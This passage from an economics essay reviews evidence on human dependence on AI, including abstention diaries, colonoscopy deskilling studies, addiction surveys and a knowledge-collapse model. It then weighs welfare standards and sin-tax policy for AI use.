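Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked people in South Korea to avoid language models for four working days and keep a diary. They recruited 11 people online, selecting those who used AI often and depended on it, and dropped one who did not follow the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

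Participants worked more slowly and often underestimated how long a task would take without AI. Some accepted lower standards, like the student who stopped perfecting her English emails to her professor. Some put tasks off until the study was over, as the Ethereum traders may have done during outages. Participants compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, a car or Google, which suggests that they mostly missed AI as a tool. One student came closer to describing a craving when she said it bothered her more than she had expected that she couldn't immediately look up whatever came into her mind.

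Participants also benefited, as they understood their work better and felt it was more their own. Several had avoided asking other people for help because they feared being a burden, but two of those who did ask found people more helpful than AI.

The student who missed instant answers also said that she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and doubted that she could. She would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. Studies that ask people to give up AI will tend to miss those who depend on it most, or include them in weeks when they need it least. The diaries also do not measure how often people wanted AI, because participants had to write at least five entries a day and the total of 200 entries is exactly the required minimum.

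### Doctors before and after AI

Clinic records can show how well doctors worked before AI arrived, a baseline that the ban and outage studies lack. The best-known example is a 2025 study by Budzyń and others of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some in the three months before the centers introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The margin of error for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

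Nobody assigned doctors or patients at random, so the season, an existing trend or a change in the patients could have caused some or all of the decline. The doctors were also using AI on other patients during the second period. If they tended to choose it for higher-risk patients, those they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and others still found a decline after statistical adjustments, but these cannot account for unrecorded differences.

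A Norwegian study found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies performed before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

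| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so a modest loss of skill is possible. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, which suggests they had never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss.

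Pedersen and colleagues suggest another reason for the disagreement. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The decline may therefore be temporary. In an eye-tracking study that the Norwegian team cites, doctors' eyes moved less when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marker might search less carefully without it, then recover once she stops expecting it. That would be a lapse of attention rather than the gradual loss of skill in Caosun and Aral's model.

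### Asking people whether they depend on AI

Surveys can cover kinds of dependence that do not appear in work records, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how they understand the questions. *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (2025) surveyed 420 people from universities in Bogotá, Colombia. The researchers sent invitations through university email, offered gift cards and excluded anyone who used AI only occasionally.

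Respondents made hypothetical choices between using AI for one, two or four weeks and receiving money for going without it. The sums ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.40 to $24), payable immediately or in three months. The sum at which a person switches from AI to money should indicate how much the AI is worth to them.

The answers do not follow the pattern expected of valuations. With immediate payment, the average switching point was about 84 cents for one week without AI and 40 cents for four weeks, although people should want more money to go without it for longer. Delaying the payment also lowered the average, when it should have raised it. Respondents who refused every offer may have been counted as zeros, which could explain both results, since longer periods and later payments would lead to more refusals.

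The survey also included a social media addiction questionnaire, reworded to be about AI. The average score was about 64 on a scale from 32 to 160, and scores were not significantly related to the money choices. People who used AI for two to three hours a day scored higher than lighter users, but those who used it for four hours or more did not score significantly higher than lighter users. The comparison for the heaviest users is weak because there were only about 40 of them.

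*Always Want to Use it for Everything* let young adults describe dependence in their own words. The study collected written answers in the summer of 2025 from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week, recruited through the paid survey site Prolific and a newsletter for Microsoft interns. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI. They typically used it several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not distinguish the two groups.

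Most of what they described was practical. They habitually used AI to save time and to hand over learning, decisions and sometimes emotional problems. One student said AI had got them through a math class, and a programmer mentioned pressure to move faster. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Both groups tended to disagree strongly that losing access would be unbearable. Many of these young adults seem to use "dependent" roughly as economists do, to mean that AI has become part of how they live and work, and few report anything like withdrawal.

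### People who say they are addicted

Reddit posts contain stronger evidence of impaired control, because researchers searched specifically for people who had lost control. Shen and colleagues searched 14 forums for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", selected the posts closest in meaning to their search terms and collected the top comments. Of the 794 entries, they kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use.

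Of these entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. In 55% of them, AI dominated the person's thoughts or behavior, and in 32% it interfered with other parts of life. Failed attempts to cut down appeared in 23%, and distress when unable to use the chatbot in 19%. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and felt physical pain in the chest when doing anything else. This is withdrawal in the addiction sense rather than lost productivity. Such accounts show that some people have serious trouble controlling their use, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

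*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) drew on a broader sample of 248,830 posts in seven communities devoted to AI companions. The Replika community supplied 62% of the posts, and the researchers took only popular posts from the Character.AI community. They extracted 8,207 interactions with companions and inferred signs of addiction from the text. Users more often described disruption to their lives when the AI acted as a coach or guardian, while AI romantic partners were more strongly linked to attachment and changes in mood. The figures reflect what people chose to write about, and popular posts may well be more dramatic than others.

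### Enthusiasm and disorder

Many scales and studies of AI addiction borrow from research on drugs, gambling, gaming and social media. A common framework, by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, has six components: preoccupation, changes in mood, a need for increasing amounts, withdrawal, conflict with other activities and relapse. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* cites criticism by Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, who warn that applying such frameworks to chatbots risks treating ordinary behavior as an illness.

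A carelessly worded questionnaire can make enthusiasm for a work tool look like addiction. A programmer who is excited about her assistant may think about it often, use it more each month because it keeps improving, and get upset when it fails an hour before a deadline. On the questionnaire, these would count as preoccupation, a need for increasing amounts and withdrawal. Companion apps raise the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues count using a companion to manage one's emotions as a sign of addiction, although many people also call a friend to feel better.

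When a disorder is rare, even a fairly accurate questionnaire will mostly flag people who do not have it. Suppose 2% of users have lost control of their use, and a questionnaire flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it correctly flags 18 people and wrongly flags 98.

Shen and colleagues accept that researchers should not turn everyday behavior into a disorder, but argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. They point out that people describe conflict and relapse as well as fascination, and that the International Classification of Diseases now includes gaming disorder, despite continuing controversy. To meet its definition, a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over the rest of life, and continue despite negative consequences. Those conditions would exclude the programmer and include the person who kept reinstalling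 the app.

Borrowed scales may also miss people who consider themselves dependent. The 74 young adults who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements on existing scales, perhaps because those statements concern distress and absorption more than delegated work. A single score cannot capture both kinds of problem. Researchers could test whether a scale detects impaired control by giving it to people before they set limits on their own AI use, then checking whether high scorers override those limits more often.

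## When dependence lowers welfare, and how to measure it

A questionnaire can show that someone depends on AI, but judging whether she is worse off for it requires a standard of welfare. Economists use several. These usually agree about goods such as bicycles and bread, but they disagree more often about habit-forming goods, because people's choices, plans and feelings about those goods can conflict.

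### Five standards of welfare

Economists usually judge welfare by the choices people make. If a woman uses a chatbot when she could have done without it, they infer that she is better off with it. They can do this without a theory of what is good for people, but they have to assume that every choice is correct.

Gruber and Köszegi's argument for taxing cigarettes relied instead on long-run preferences, which leave out the pull of the present.

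In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Bernheim and Rangel tried to avoid favoring either a person's plans or her later choices. Her choices can depend on a frame, which is a feature of the situation that doesn't affect how good the options are, such as which one is the default. They count one option as better for her than another if she never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame. If her choice changes with the frame, the two options remain unranked. Economists may also exclude choices she makes while mistaken about the facts.

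Psychologists often measure people's experienced well-being, meaning how they feel from moment to moment or how satisfied they say they are, rather than inferring welfare from their choices. The chatbot trials used this approach, with questions about mood and loneliness.

Another standard is what a person would endorse if she knew the consequences and had time to think about them. This can differ from her long-run preferences, because she can plan calmly and still be misinformed. The Turkish students who learned less with a plain chatbot did not notice, so planning further ahead would not have helped them.

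The standards can give very different results for a student who plans on Sunday to write Tuesday's essay himself, then has a chatbot write it. Suppose he values avoiding the effort of writing at $30 and what he would learn, which benefits him later, at $40, but gives everything after the present day half its proper weight. On Sunday he halves both values, so the learning ($20) outweighs the effort ($15) and he plans to write. By Tuesday the effort is immediate and counts for the full $30, while the learning still counts for only $20, so he uses the chatbot.

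| Standard | Is he better off for using the chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Choices as made | Yes, because he chose it |
| Long-run preferences | No, he loses $10 |
| Choices consistent across frames | No verdict, because he chooses differently on Sunday and Tuesday |
| Experienced well-being | Yes on Tuesday, unclear after that |
| Endorsement on reflection | No if he took the course to learn, perhaps yes if he only needs the credit |

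Bernheim and Rangel's standard can determine which option is better for him only when self-control makes no difference. If the learning were worth less than $30, he would choose the chatbot on either day, and if it were worth more than $60, he would choose to write on either day. Between those figures the standard can't rank the two options, and those are the cases in which a limit on his use might help him.

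Endorsement on reflection is the most appealing of the five for judging reliance on AI because it takes account of both weak will and ignorance, but it is also the hardest to observe. Researchers could approximate it by telling people what the experiments on skill have found, then asking what limits they would like on their own use.

At least one AI developer, Anthropic, has adopted this standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, whether reliance is acceptable depends on whether the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if she has said that she wants to improve her skills.

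OpenAI's approach to emotional reliance is more clinical. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*, the company trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, and clinicians helped define which attachments are unhealthy. The two approaches could conflict over a user who, after careful thought, is content to have a chatbot as her only confidant.

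### Losses to the user

Someone who overlooks some of the costs of using AI is worse off than if she had never used it only if those costs are larger than her surplus as she sees it. That surplus is the value of her use minus the price and the future costs she takes into account. In the earlier example of three users, the overlooked costs were larger than the surplus for the user who did not know she was losing skill, but not for the one with present bias.

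A user can also be worse off without making any mistake. Her employer may decide how much AI she uses while she bears the loss of skill, as in the augmentation trap. She can even be worse off because of an assistant she never opens, if resisting it takes effort.

### Dependence that does no harm

Suppose that a translator's work is worth $1,000 a month unaided and $1,100 with AI. AI is free, and her output with it does not depend on her skill. After some years, her unaided output has fallen to $500 a month. She now depends heavily on AI, but she still produces $100 a month more than if she had never used it.

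This gain depends on the AI staying available and cheap. If the AI failed in one month out of six, her average output would fall back to 1.0. If the provider charged more than 0.1 a month, she would be worse off than if she had never started. She would still pay up to 0.6, though, because her unaided work is now worth so little.

Calculators meet these conditions easily. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. But in the later review, by Ellington, the clear gains came when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though calculators did no harm. The earlier review, by Hembree and Dessart, found that sustained use in fourth grade held back basic skills. Children of that age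 are still learning arithmetic, so this fits the evidence that AI poses more risk to novices than to people who already have a skill.

Margondai and colleagues also cite a review of 57 studies in which older adults who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because cognitive decline may itself lead people to use less technology.

The calculator studies are a good reason not to assume that every tool that replaces a skill does harm, but they are a poor guide to the effects of AI. Margondai and colleagues point out that a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the thinking to the student, while AI can compose the whole argument. They regard the idea that this makes AI more harmful as a hypothesis with little support so far. A calculator's owner also pays for it once, and its maker cannot later raise the price, change how it works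 or switch it off.

### Adopting AI because others do

Competition can lead people to adopt AI even when all of them would be better off without it. Suppose that using AI harms each student by $20 because it weakens his skills. A student gains $30 by getting ahead if he uses AI and his classmates do not, and loses $30 by falling behind if they use it and he does not. Each student is then better off using AI, whatever the others do. But if they all use it, nobody gets ahead, and each is $20 worse off than if none of them had used it.

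Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, looked for this kind of rat race among parents of teenagers. In their main experiment, 993 American parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. The researchers told them that one participant in a hundred would receive the subscription if the parent's figure was larger than a randomly drawn sum of money, and would otherwise receive the money. Under this procedure, parents do best by answering honestly. Only about half of those recruited passed a comprehension test on the procedure, and the researchers excluded the rest.

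Parents gave a dollar figure for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The average figure rose from about $17 at 20% to about $28 at 80%, an increase of $1.83 for every 10 percentage points.

All the parents read that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. A random half also read a warning about the lower exam scores in the Turkish trial. The warning lowered parents' estimates of AI's effect on thinking skills by 16 percentage points. It lowered what they would pay by only 36 cents, which is not significantly different from zero, but it raised the share who would have preferred that no student could use AI from 44% to 57%.

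Of the 993 parents, 458 preferred a world without AI in education and had a child who used it. These preferences are consistent, because one concerns their own child and the other concerns everyone. Assessing welfare one family at a time will miss the harm, because each family may be choosing correctly given what the others do.

The second experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that information alone will not be enough to change adoption. It involved 999 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada and left out the message about short-term benefits. The same warning then lowered what parents would pay by $4.22, or about a fifth. The reduction was largest in the situations where most teenagers used AI, even though pressure to keep up should have made parents least responsive there.

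Parents might also pay more when AI is popular because they take popularity as a sign of quality. To test this, the researchers told 674 parents that either 40% or 80% of teenagers in their state used AI. The higher figure did not significantly change how good they thought a leading AI product was or whether they wanted a ban, which counts against this explanation. When the 458 parents explained why they let their child use AI, a fifth mentioned social pressure, the most common reason. The evidence for a rat race is fairly good, but the size of the effect is less certain because each parent answered for all four situations side by side and may have felt that the figures should rise.

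### Harm to shared knowledge

AI use can also harm people with no connection to the user. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post the solution on Stack Overflow, where others can find it, but if AI fixes the bug for her, she has nothing to post.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model this externality. In their model, good decisions require both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. When people work to understand their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. They ignore this contribution when deciding how hard to work, because it is too small to affect them. AI gives them advice about their own case, so they put in less effort and the community learns less.

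General knowledge also goes out of date. If K is how precisely a community understands the world, E is what its members' efforts add in one period, and d is how much the world changes, then

1/K next period = 1/(K + E) + d

Suppose d is 0.1 and E is 5. Knowledge then stays at 5, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If AI reduces E to 2, knowledge declines toward about 3.6. It will fall further, because people with less general knowledge get less out of studying their own case and so study it less.

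How far it falls depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by more than 4%, the model can have a threshold like those in Becker and Murphy's theory. A community that starts above the threshold keeps much of its knowledge, and one that starts below it eventually loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the threshold. Beyond a certain accuracy, every community ends up with no general knowledge, and advice about particular cases becomes useless.

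That is a very strong response, since a 10% fall in the reward would have to reduce effort by about a third. If effort responds less, knowledge shrinks but does not collapse at any given level of AI accuracy. Even then, sufficiently accurate AI lowers long-run welfare, although modest accuracy may raise it. Better ways of pooling what people know always raise welfare in the main model.

The bleakest results depend on assuming that understanding your own case is worth nothing without general knowledge, and that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. The second assumption is already wrong in mathematics, where AI produces new results that computers can check. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add some general knowledge, the total amount of it settles at a low level instead of zero. However, they hold AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves, and in practice both are likely to improve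 together.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people within each generation of the model are identical and that the generations never overlap. A real community includes older people who teach and people who enjoy learning for its own sake, and they may keep contributing when the reward falls. This makes a complete collapse less likely, but everyone else still has a reason to learn less.

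AI can also help pool what people know, though not always reliably. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that systems trained on local or specialized information improve learning in every setting the paper considers, while replacing them with a single global system worsens learning in at least one respect.

The evidence so far is more about how much people contribute to online communities than about how much those communities know. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite research showing that activity on Stack Overflow has fallen as programmers have turned to AI, and that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Communities may not know less as a result, since somebody could already have answered many of the questions that people no longer post.

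MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) derives a drastic policy from the model: a temporary moratorium on AI that gives personal recommendations, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The moratorium seems to do little harm partly because the model measures welfare as an average over an unlimited future, so losses in any limited period do not affect the result. Better public forums and open collections of knowledge would be safer first steps, since they do not require anyone to accept worse advice.

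### Habits that spread between tasks

Even if AI improves one kind of work, habit may lead people to use it for another kind where it lowers welfare. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026) model this in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*. In their model, two people make a product together and share its value equally. Each can do her part by hand, have AI do it or do nothing. Like Meng, Baumann and colleagues assume that AI's work gets worse as more people use it.

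In the paper's numerical example, each part done by hand adds 3 to the product's value, and each partner gets 1.5 of that. Using AI costs 0.7. Without AI, people still write poetry because doing it by hand costs 1, but nobody does busy-work, which costs 1.8.

With busy-work, everyone uses AI and is 0.8 better off, even after the decline in quality. With poetry, people take up AI until a user loses as much from the drop in quality as the 0.3 she gains by saving effort, which happens when 40% of people use it. Her partner loses the same amount, but she ignores that loss, so welfare falls by 0.12 per person.

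Baumann and colleagues then suppose that habit makes people work the same way on both tasks. The table shows average welfare when people spend half their time on each task.

| How people choose | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each task | 1.00 | 1.34 | +0.34 |
| The same way for both tasks | 1.60 | 0.95 | −0.65 |

When people work the same way on both tasks, 93% of them use AI for everything, including poetry. The result is nearly the same when they can switch between ways of working at a penalty of 0.2.

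However, much of the reversal comes from the figures without AI. Without AI, people who have to treat both tasks alike do the busy-work by hand, which benefits their partners. But a habit of using AI might not come with an equally strong habit of working by hand. If people without AI could choose freely, their welfare would be 1.00, and introducing AI would lower it by only 0.05.

The harm also depends on AI getting worse as its use spreads, which has not happened so far. The idea that use spreads from one task to another is better supported, because Suh and colleagues found a link between practical and emotional use.

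### The payment people ask to give up AI

Economists often value free digital products by asking how much money people would accept to go without them. Dependence raises this amount even when it doesn't benefit the user.

When the translator first tried AI, she would have asked for 0.1, or $100, to give it up for a month. Now that her unaided output has fallen to 0.5, she would ask for 0.6, or $600, though AI is no better than before. Each amount is what she would lose by going without AI for the next month. But she is still only $100 a month better off than if AI had never existed. The other $500 reflects her lost skill, and a survey would count it as a benefit of AI.

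The rat race also distorts the payment people ask for to give up AI. In the example of the competing students, a family would ask for $10 to be the only one to give it up, because falling behind costs $30 and the recovered skill is worth $20. Adding up these payments would suggest that AI benefits each student by $10, even though each would gain $20 if everyone stopped using it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who accepted each sum to estimate the average and median payments users would require.

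| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average payment for a month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median payment for a month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Collis and Brynjolfsson earlier estimated the consumer surplus from AI at $97 billion for 2024, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Nguyen continues the series in an online tracker, *What is generative AI worth?*, and estimates the surplus at $183 billion for July 2026.

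The low median suggests that most users don't depend heavily on AI, at least for their income. Someone who had lost half her ability to earn a living without AI would not accept $11 to give it up for a month. The low median also means that if AI did users more than about $11 a month of harm that they had overlooked, half of them would be worse off with it.

Dependence could matter much more among the people who value AI most. About 12% of respondents refused $500 to give up AI. The estimate values AI at $500 for each of them, which contributes $60 to the average of $124.50. Nearly half of the measured surplus therefore comes from people who may gain enormously from AI, may have become unable to work without it, or both. The survey cannot distinguish these cases. It was also hypothetical, and refusing $500 is easier when the offer isn't real.

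The growth in the surplus is equally hard to interpret. Of the $56 billion increase between July 2025 and March 2026, about $31 billion came from higher payments per user, $19 billion from new users and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. Better models and deeper dependence would both raise the payment per user. Nguyen reports that this payment fell slightly between March and July 2026, which counts against a rapid rise in dependence. However, each survey used a new sample, and recent adopters who care less about AI may have lowered the average.

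Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out effects such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise. But the estimate already includes part of a user's own loss of skill and counts it as a gain, because losing skill raises the payment she asks for to give up AI. They also suggest that people might want more than twelve times the monthly payment to give up AI for a year, which would make their annual figure too low. That is plausible for someone who could postpone her work for a month but not for a year. Lost skill has the opposite effect, because a translator who had lost skill would recover some of it during a year without AI and would ask for less in the twelfth month than in the first.

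A long break could show how much of the payment reflects dependence. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and other economists paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and found that they valued Facebook less afterward. Researchers could repeat this with AI at work, using a break long enough for skills to return, and test people's unaided work before and after. If the translator's payment fell from $600 to $300 while her unaided output rose by $300, half of the original $600 would have reflected skill she had lost but could regain.

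## Taxes, prices and firms' incentives to build habits

Governments tax cigarettes, alcohol and sugary drinks partly because buyers overlook some of the harm these goods do them later. A tax can raise the price to reflect that harm. But companies set prices too, and a company that sells a habit-forming good may profit from the habit.

### A tax equal to the ignored cost

In the earlier example of three users, each hour of AI use later costs the user $6 in lost skill. The present-biased user counts only $3 of this, so she uses AI for 7 hours a week instead of 4. A tax of $3 an hour would bring her down to 4 hours. After *a* hours in a week, another hour is worth 10 − *a* dollars to her now, and she stops when this equals the $3 she counts plus the $3 tax.

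The right tax therefore equals the part of the future cost that the user ignores. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) similarly argue in *Sin Taxes* that, for internalities in general, a government needs to know how much people underestimate the harm, and that the total harm is a poor guide to this. Even a very harmful good needs no tax for its buyers' sake if they already take all the harm into account.

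The size of the tax needed also depends on how much weight the user gives it when she chooses. If she pays it at the end of the month, she may give it half weight, like any other later cost, and it would then have to be $6. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, assume that people discount all prices this way, because money spent today leaves less to spend later. Buyers may also fail to notice a tax. According to *Shrouded Sin Taxes* (2024), a study of online sports betting, a tax has to be twice as large if buyers notice only half of it, and it corrects nothing if they notice none of it.

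### One tax for different users

A government cannot see who is present-biased, so it has to charge everyone the same rate. Suppose it taxes one careful user and one present-biased user and divides the revenue equally between them. Each dollar of tax reduces each user's time by an hour.

| Tax per hour | Careful user's hours | Present-biased user's hours | Careful user's net gain | Present-biased user's net gain | Joint gain |
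|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 7 | $8.00 | $3.50 | $11.50 |
| $1.50 | 2.5 | 5.5 | $9.125 | $4.625 | $13.75 |
| $3.00 | 1 | 4 | $8.00 | $3.50 | $11.50 |

The best single tax is $1.50. With it, the careful user uses slightly too little AI and the present-biased user slightly too much. A $3 tax fully corrects the present-biased user's overuse, but it cuts the careful user's use so much that the two users' combined gain is no higher than with no tax.

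Small taxes work especially well. Leaving aside the revenue, the first 10 cents of tax costs the careful user half a cent, because her last few minutes of use were worth almost nothing to her, but it benefits the present-biased user by almost 30 cents, because her last few minutes were harming her at a rate of $3 an hour. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that, in their model, some tax raises total welfare whenever some people have self-control problems, whatever the mix of tastes and self-control problems in the population.

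In the example, both users gain from the $1.50 tax. The present-biased user pays $8.25 and gets back $6, so the careful user receives more than she pays. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006), in *Optimal sin taxes*, prove that a tax can benefit everyone in this way and show that the best tax can be large even when self-control problems are fairly mild. In one of their earlier examples, the future harm from a bag of potato chips is twice its price, and half of buyers give the future 90% of its proper weight, which makes the best tax 14.9% of the price.

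This result depends on the biased user being the heavier user. Suppose we replace the careful user with the enthusiast, who also uses AI for 7 hours but counts the full cost. Each user now gets back exactly what she pays in tax. The $1.50 tax makes the present-biased user about $3.38 better off and the enthusiast about $1.13 worse off. It is reasonable to assume that people with poor self-control buy more cigarettes, but among programmers, the heaviest AI users may be those who benefit most from it.

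Here, the best rate equals the average ignored cost only because both users respond equally to price. If the present-biased user cut her use by two hours for each dollar of tax, the best rate would be $2. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009) concludes that, under reasonable assumptions, the best tax exceeds the average distortion from self-control problems. It also finds that voters with these problems typically end up with a tax below the best rate.

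### What a ban does

The next table adds the unaware user, who ignores the full $6 cost. The average ignored cost is now $3, so the best single tax is $3.

| User | No policy | $3 tax, revenue shared equally | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $8.00 | $12.50 | $0 |
| Present-biased | $3.50 | $8.00 | $0 |
| Unaware | −$10.00 | −$5.50 | $0 |
| Total | $1.50 | $15.00 | $0 |

The ban helps only the unaware user, while the other two lose everything they gained from AI. It saves the unaware user more than the tax does, but telling her about the lost skill would help her even more, because she would then use AI for 4 hours and gain $8. Even if every user were unaware, a $6 tax would do better than a ban, because each would still use AI for the 4 hours that are worthwhile. O'Donoghue and Rabin likewise expect bans to rarely be the best policy.

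### Who bears the tax

A common objection to taxes on harmful goods is that they fall more heavily on poor people. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, weigh this against the benefit of correcting buyers' mistakes. The best tax is higher if demand responds strongly to price, or if poorer buyers make larger mistakes or respond more to price than richer ones. It is lower if poorer people buy more of the good because their tastes differ.

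They estimated each of these for sugary drinks in the United States. Households with incomes below $10,000 bought about 101 liters per adult a year, twice as much as households with incomes above $100,000. To measure mistakes, they surveyed 18,000 households about nutrition and self-control, then predicted what each would buy with a dietitian's knowledge and perfect self-control. Overconsumption made up 37% to 48% of purchases in the poorest households and 27% to 32% in the richest. They estimated the best national tax at 1 to 2.1 cents an ounce, or 28% to 59% of the price.

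So poor households would pay more of the tax but also gain more from drinking less soda. The estimate assumes that people who know less about nutrition don't like soda more for reasons the survey didn't measure. That is doubtful, because people who love soda have little reason to read about sugar.

The best tax for a single city could be as much as 60% lower, because people can shop outside the city. A national tax on AI would face a similar problem, since users could switch to a foreign service or run a downloadable model on their own computers.

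Results for cigarettes are similar. In *A Theory of Government Regulation of Addictive Bads*, Gruber and Kőszegi (2002) find that poorer smokers respond much more to price, so they benefit more from a tax that helps them control their smoking. They estimate that cigarette taxes favor the poor for most plausible values of the model's parameters.

### Whether taxes make smokers happier

Cigarette sales cannot settle whether smokers benefit from taxes, so Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, used surveys from the United States and Canada that asked people how happy they were. They matched the answers to changes in state and provincial cigarette taxes. Within each place, they compared people whose other characteristics suggested they were likely to smoke with people who were not likely to.

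In both countries, likely smokers became happier when cigarette taxes rose. The published version, *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier*, reports that other excise taxes had no such effect.

The finding fits present-biased smokers who know about their bias and value the tax as a commitment device. Gruber and Mullainathan point out that most other theories predict something else. The tax would make a rational planner less happy, and also a naive smoker, who sees no problem for it to solve. In Bernheim and Rangel's theory, a smoker in the "hot" mode buys cigarettes at any price. In Gul and Pesendorfer's, a cigarette is just as tempting after the tax as long as the smoker can afford it.

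Gruber and Mullainathan themselves call the effects surprisingly large. Their size is a reason for some doubt, because many of the likely smokers did not smoke, so the effect on those who did would have to be even larger.

### Choosing the price in advance

O'Donoghue and Rabin also propose that the government set a high tax on each purchase and sell, in advance, a cheap license that exempts the holder. Suppose a university charged students a high fee for each essay written by its chatbot, but waived the fee for anyone who had bought a one-cent license the week before. A student who plans to write his own essays has no reason to buy the license, so when an essay is due and he is tempted to use the chatbot, the fee deters him from abandoning his plan.

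This works even for a naive student. He expects to keep to his plan, so he would never ask for a limit on his use, but he also does not buy the license.

The scheme fails for people who misjudge the harm itself, because they make the same error when deciding a week ahead. It may also fail for people with projection bias, who might buy a license on a day when the chatbot seems unusually appealing. Students who forget to buy a license pay the high fee even when using the chatbot would be sensible. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore recommend a lower tax if many people will not have a license.

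### How well a tax fits AI

A tax can correct overuse only if it raises the price of each additional hour of use, but for many AI users that hour is free because they pay either nothing or a flat monthly fee. A government could tax providers on the hours they supply, but if a provider passed the tax on as a higher monthly fee, an additional hour would still be free. Fewer people would subscribe, and the higher fee would give those who did no reason to use AI less.

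A tax on computing would also fall on the wrong uses. Writing a school essay with a chatbot takes far less computing than searching a large program for bugs with a coding assistant, but the student may lose more learning than the programmer. The tax would barely affect the student and could be a serious expense for the programmer.

At work, the employer often chooses the tool and pays for it. The tax should then equal the part of the worker's loss that the manager ignores. In the earlier skill-loss example, a manager with a discount rate of 0.5 hands 31% of the work to AI, while the worker, whose discount rate is 0.1, would choose 12.5%. A tax of 0.375 per unit of work handed over would reduce the manager's choice to 12.5% and cost the employer about 5% of what the worker produces. But a manager as patient as the worker should pay no tax, and governments can't observe managers' patience any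 better than users' self-control.

The largest gap is that nobody has measured how much of the harm from AI use its users ignore. One method is to inform some buyers and measure how much this changes what they will pay. Allcott and Taubinsky did this for energy-saving lightbulbs and found that clear information about electricity costs raised demand somewhat, but too little to justify banning the old kind. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the warning that Bursztyn and colleagues gave to parents, but its effect on what parents would pay for a subscription differed greatly between the two experiments. That effect also reflects only what parents did not know about harm to their children, and leaves out problems of self-control.

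A tax on AI would also affect the distribution of income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, note that automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital, which has led to calls for higher taxes on capital. In their model, however, it is initially best to subsidize AI. The model has cognitive workers, such as analysts, and manual workers. If the government takes too much from cognitive workers to help manual workers, the cognitive workers will choose to earn less. AI competes more closely with cognitive work, so it narrows the pay gap between the two groups. Cognitive workers then have less reason to choose lower earnings, which makes redistribution easier.

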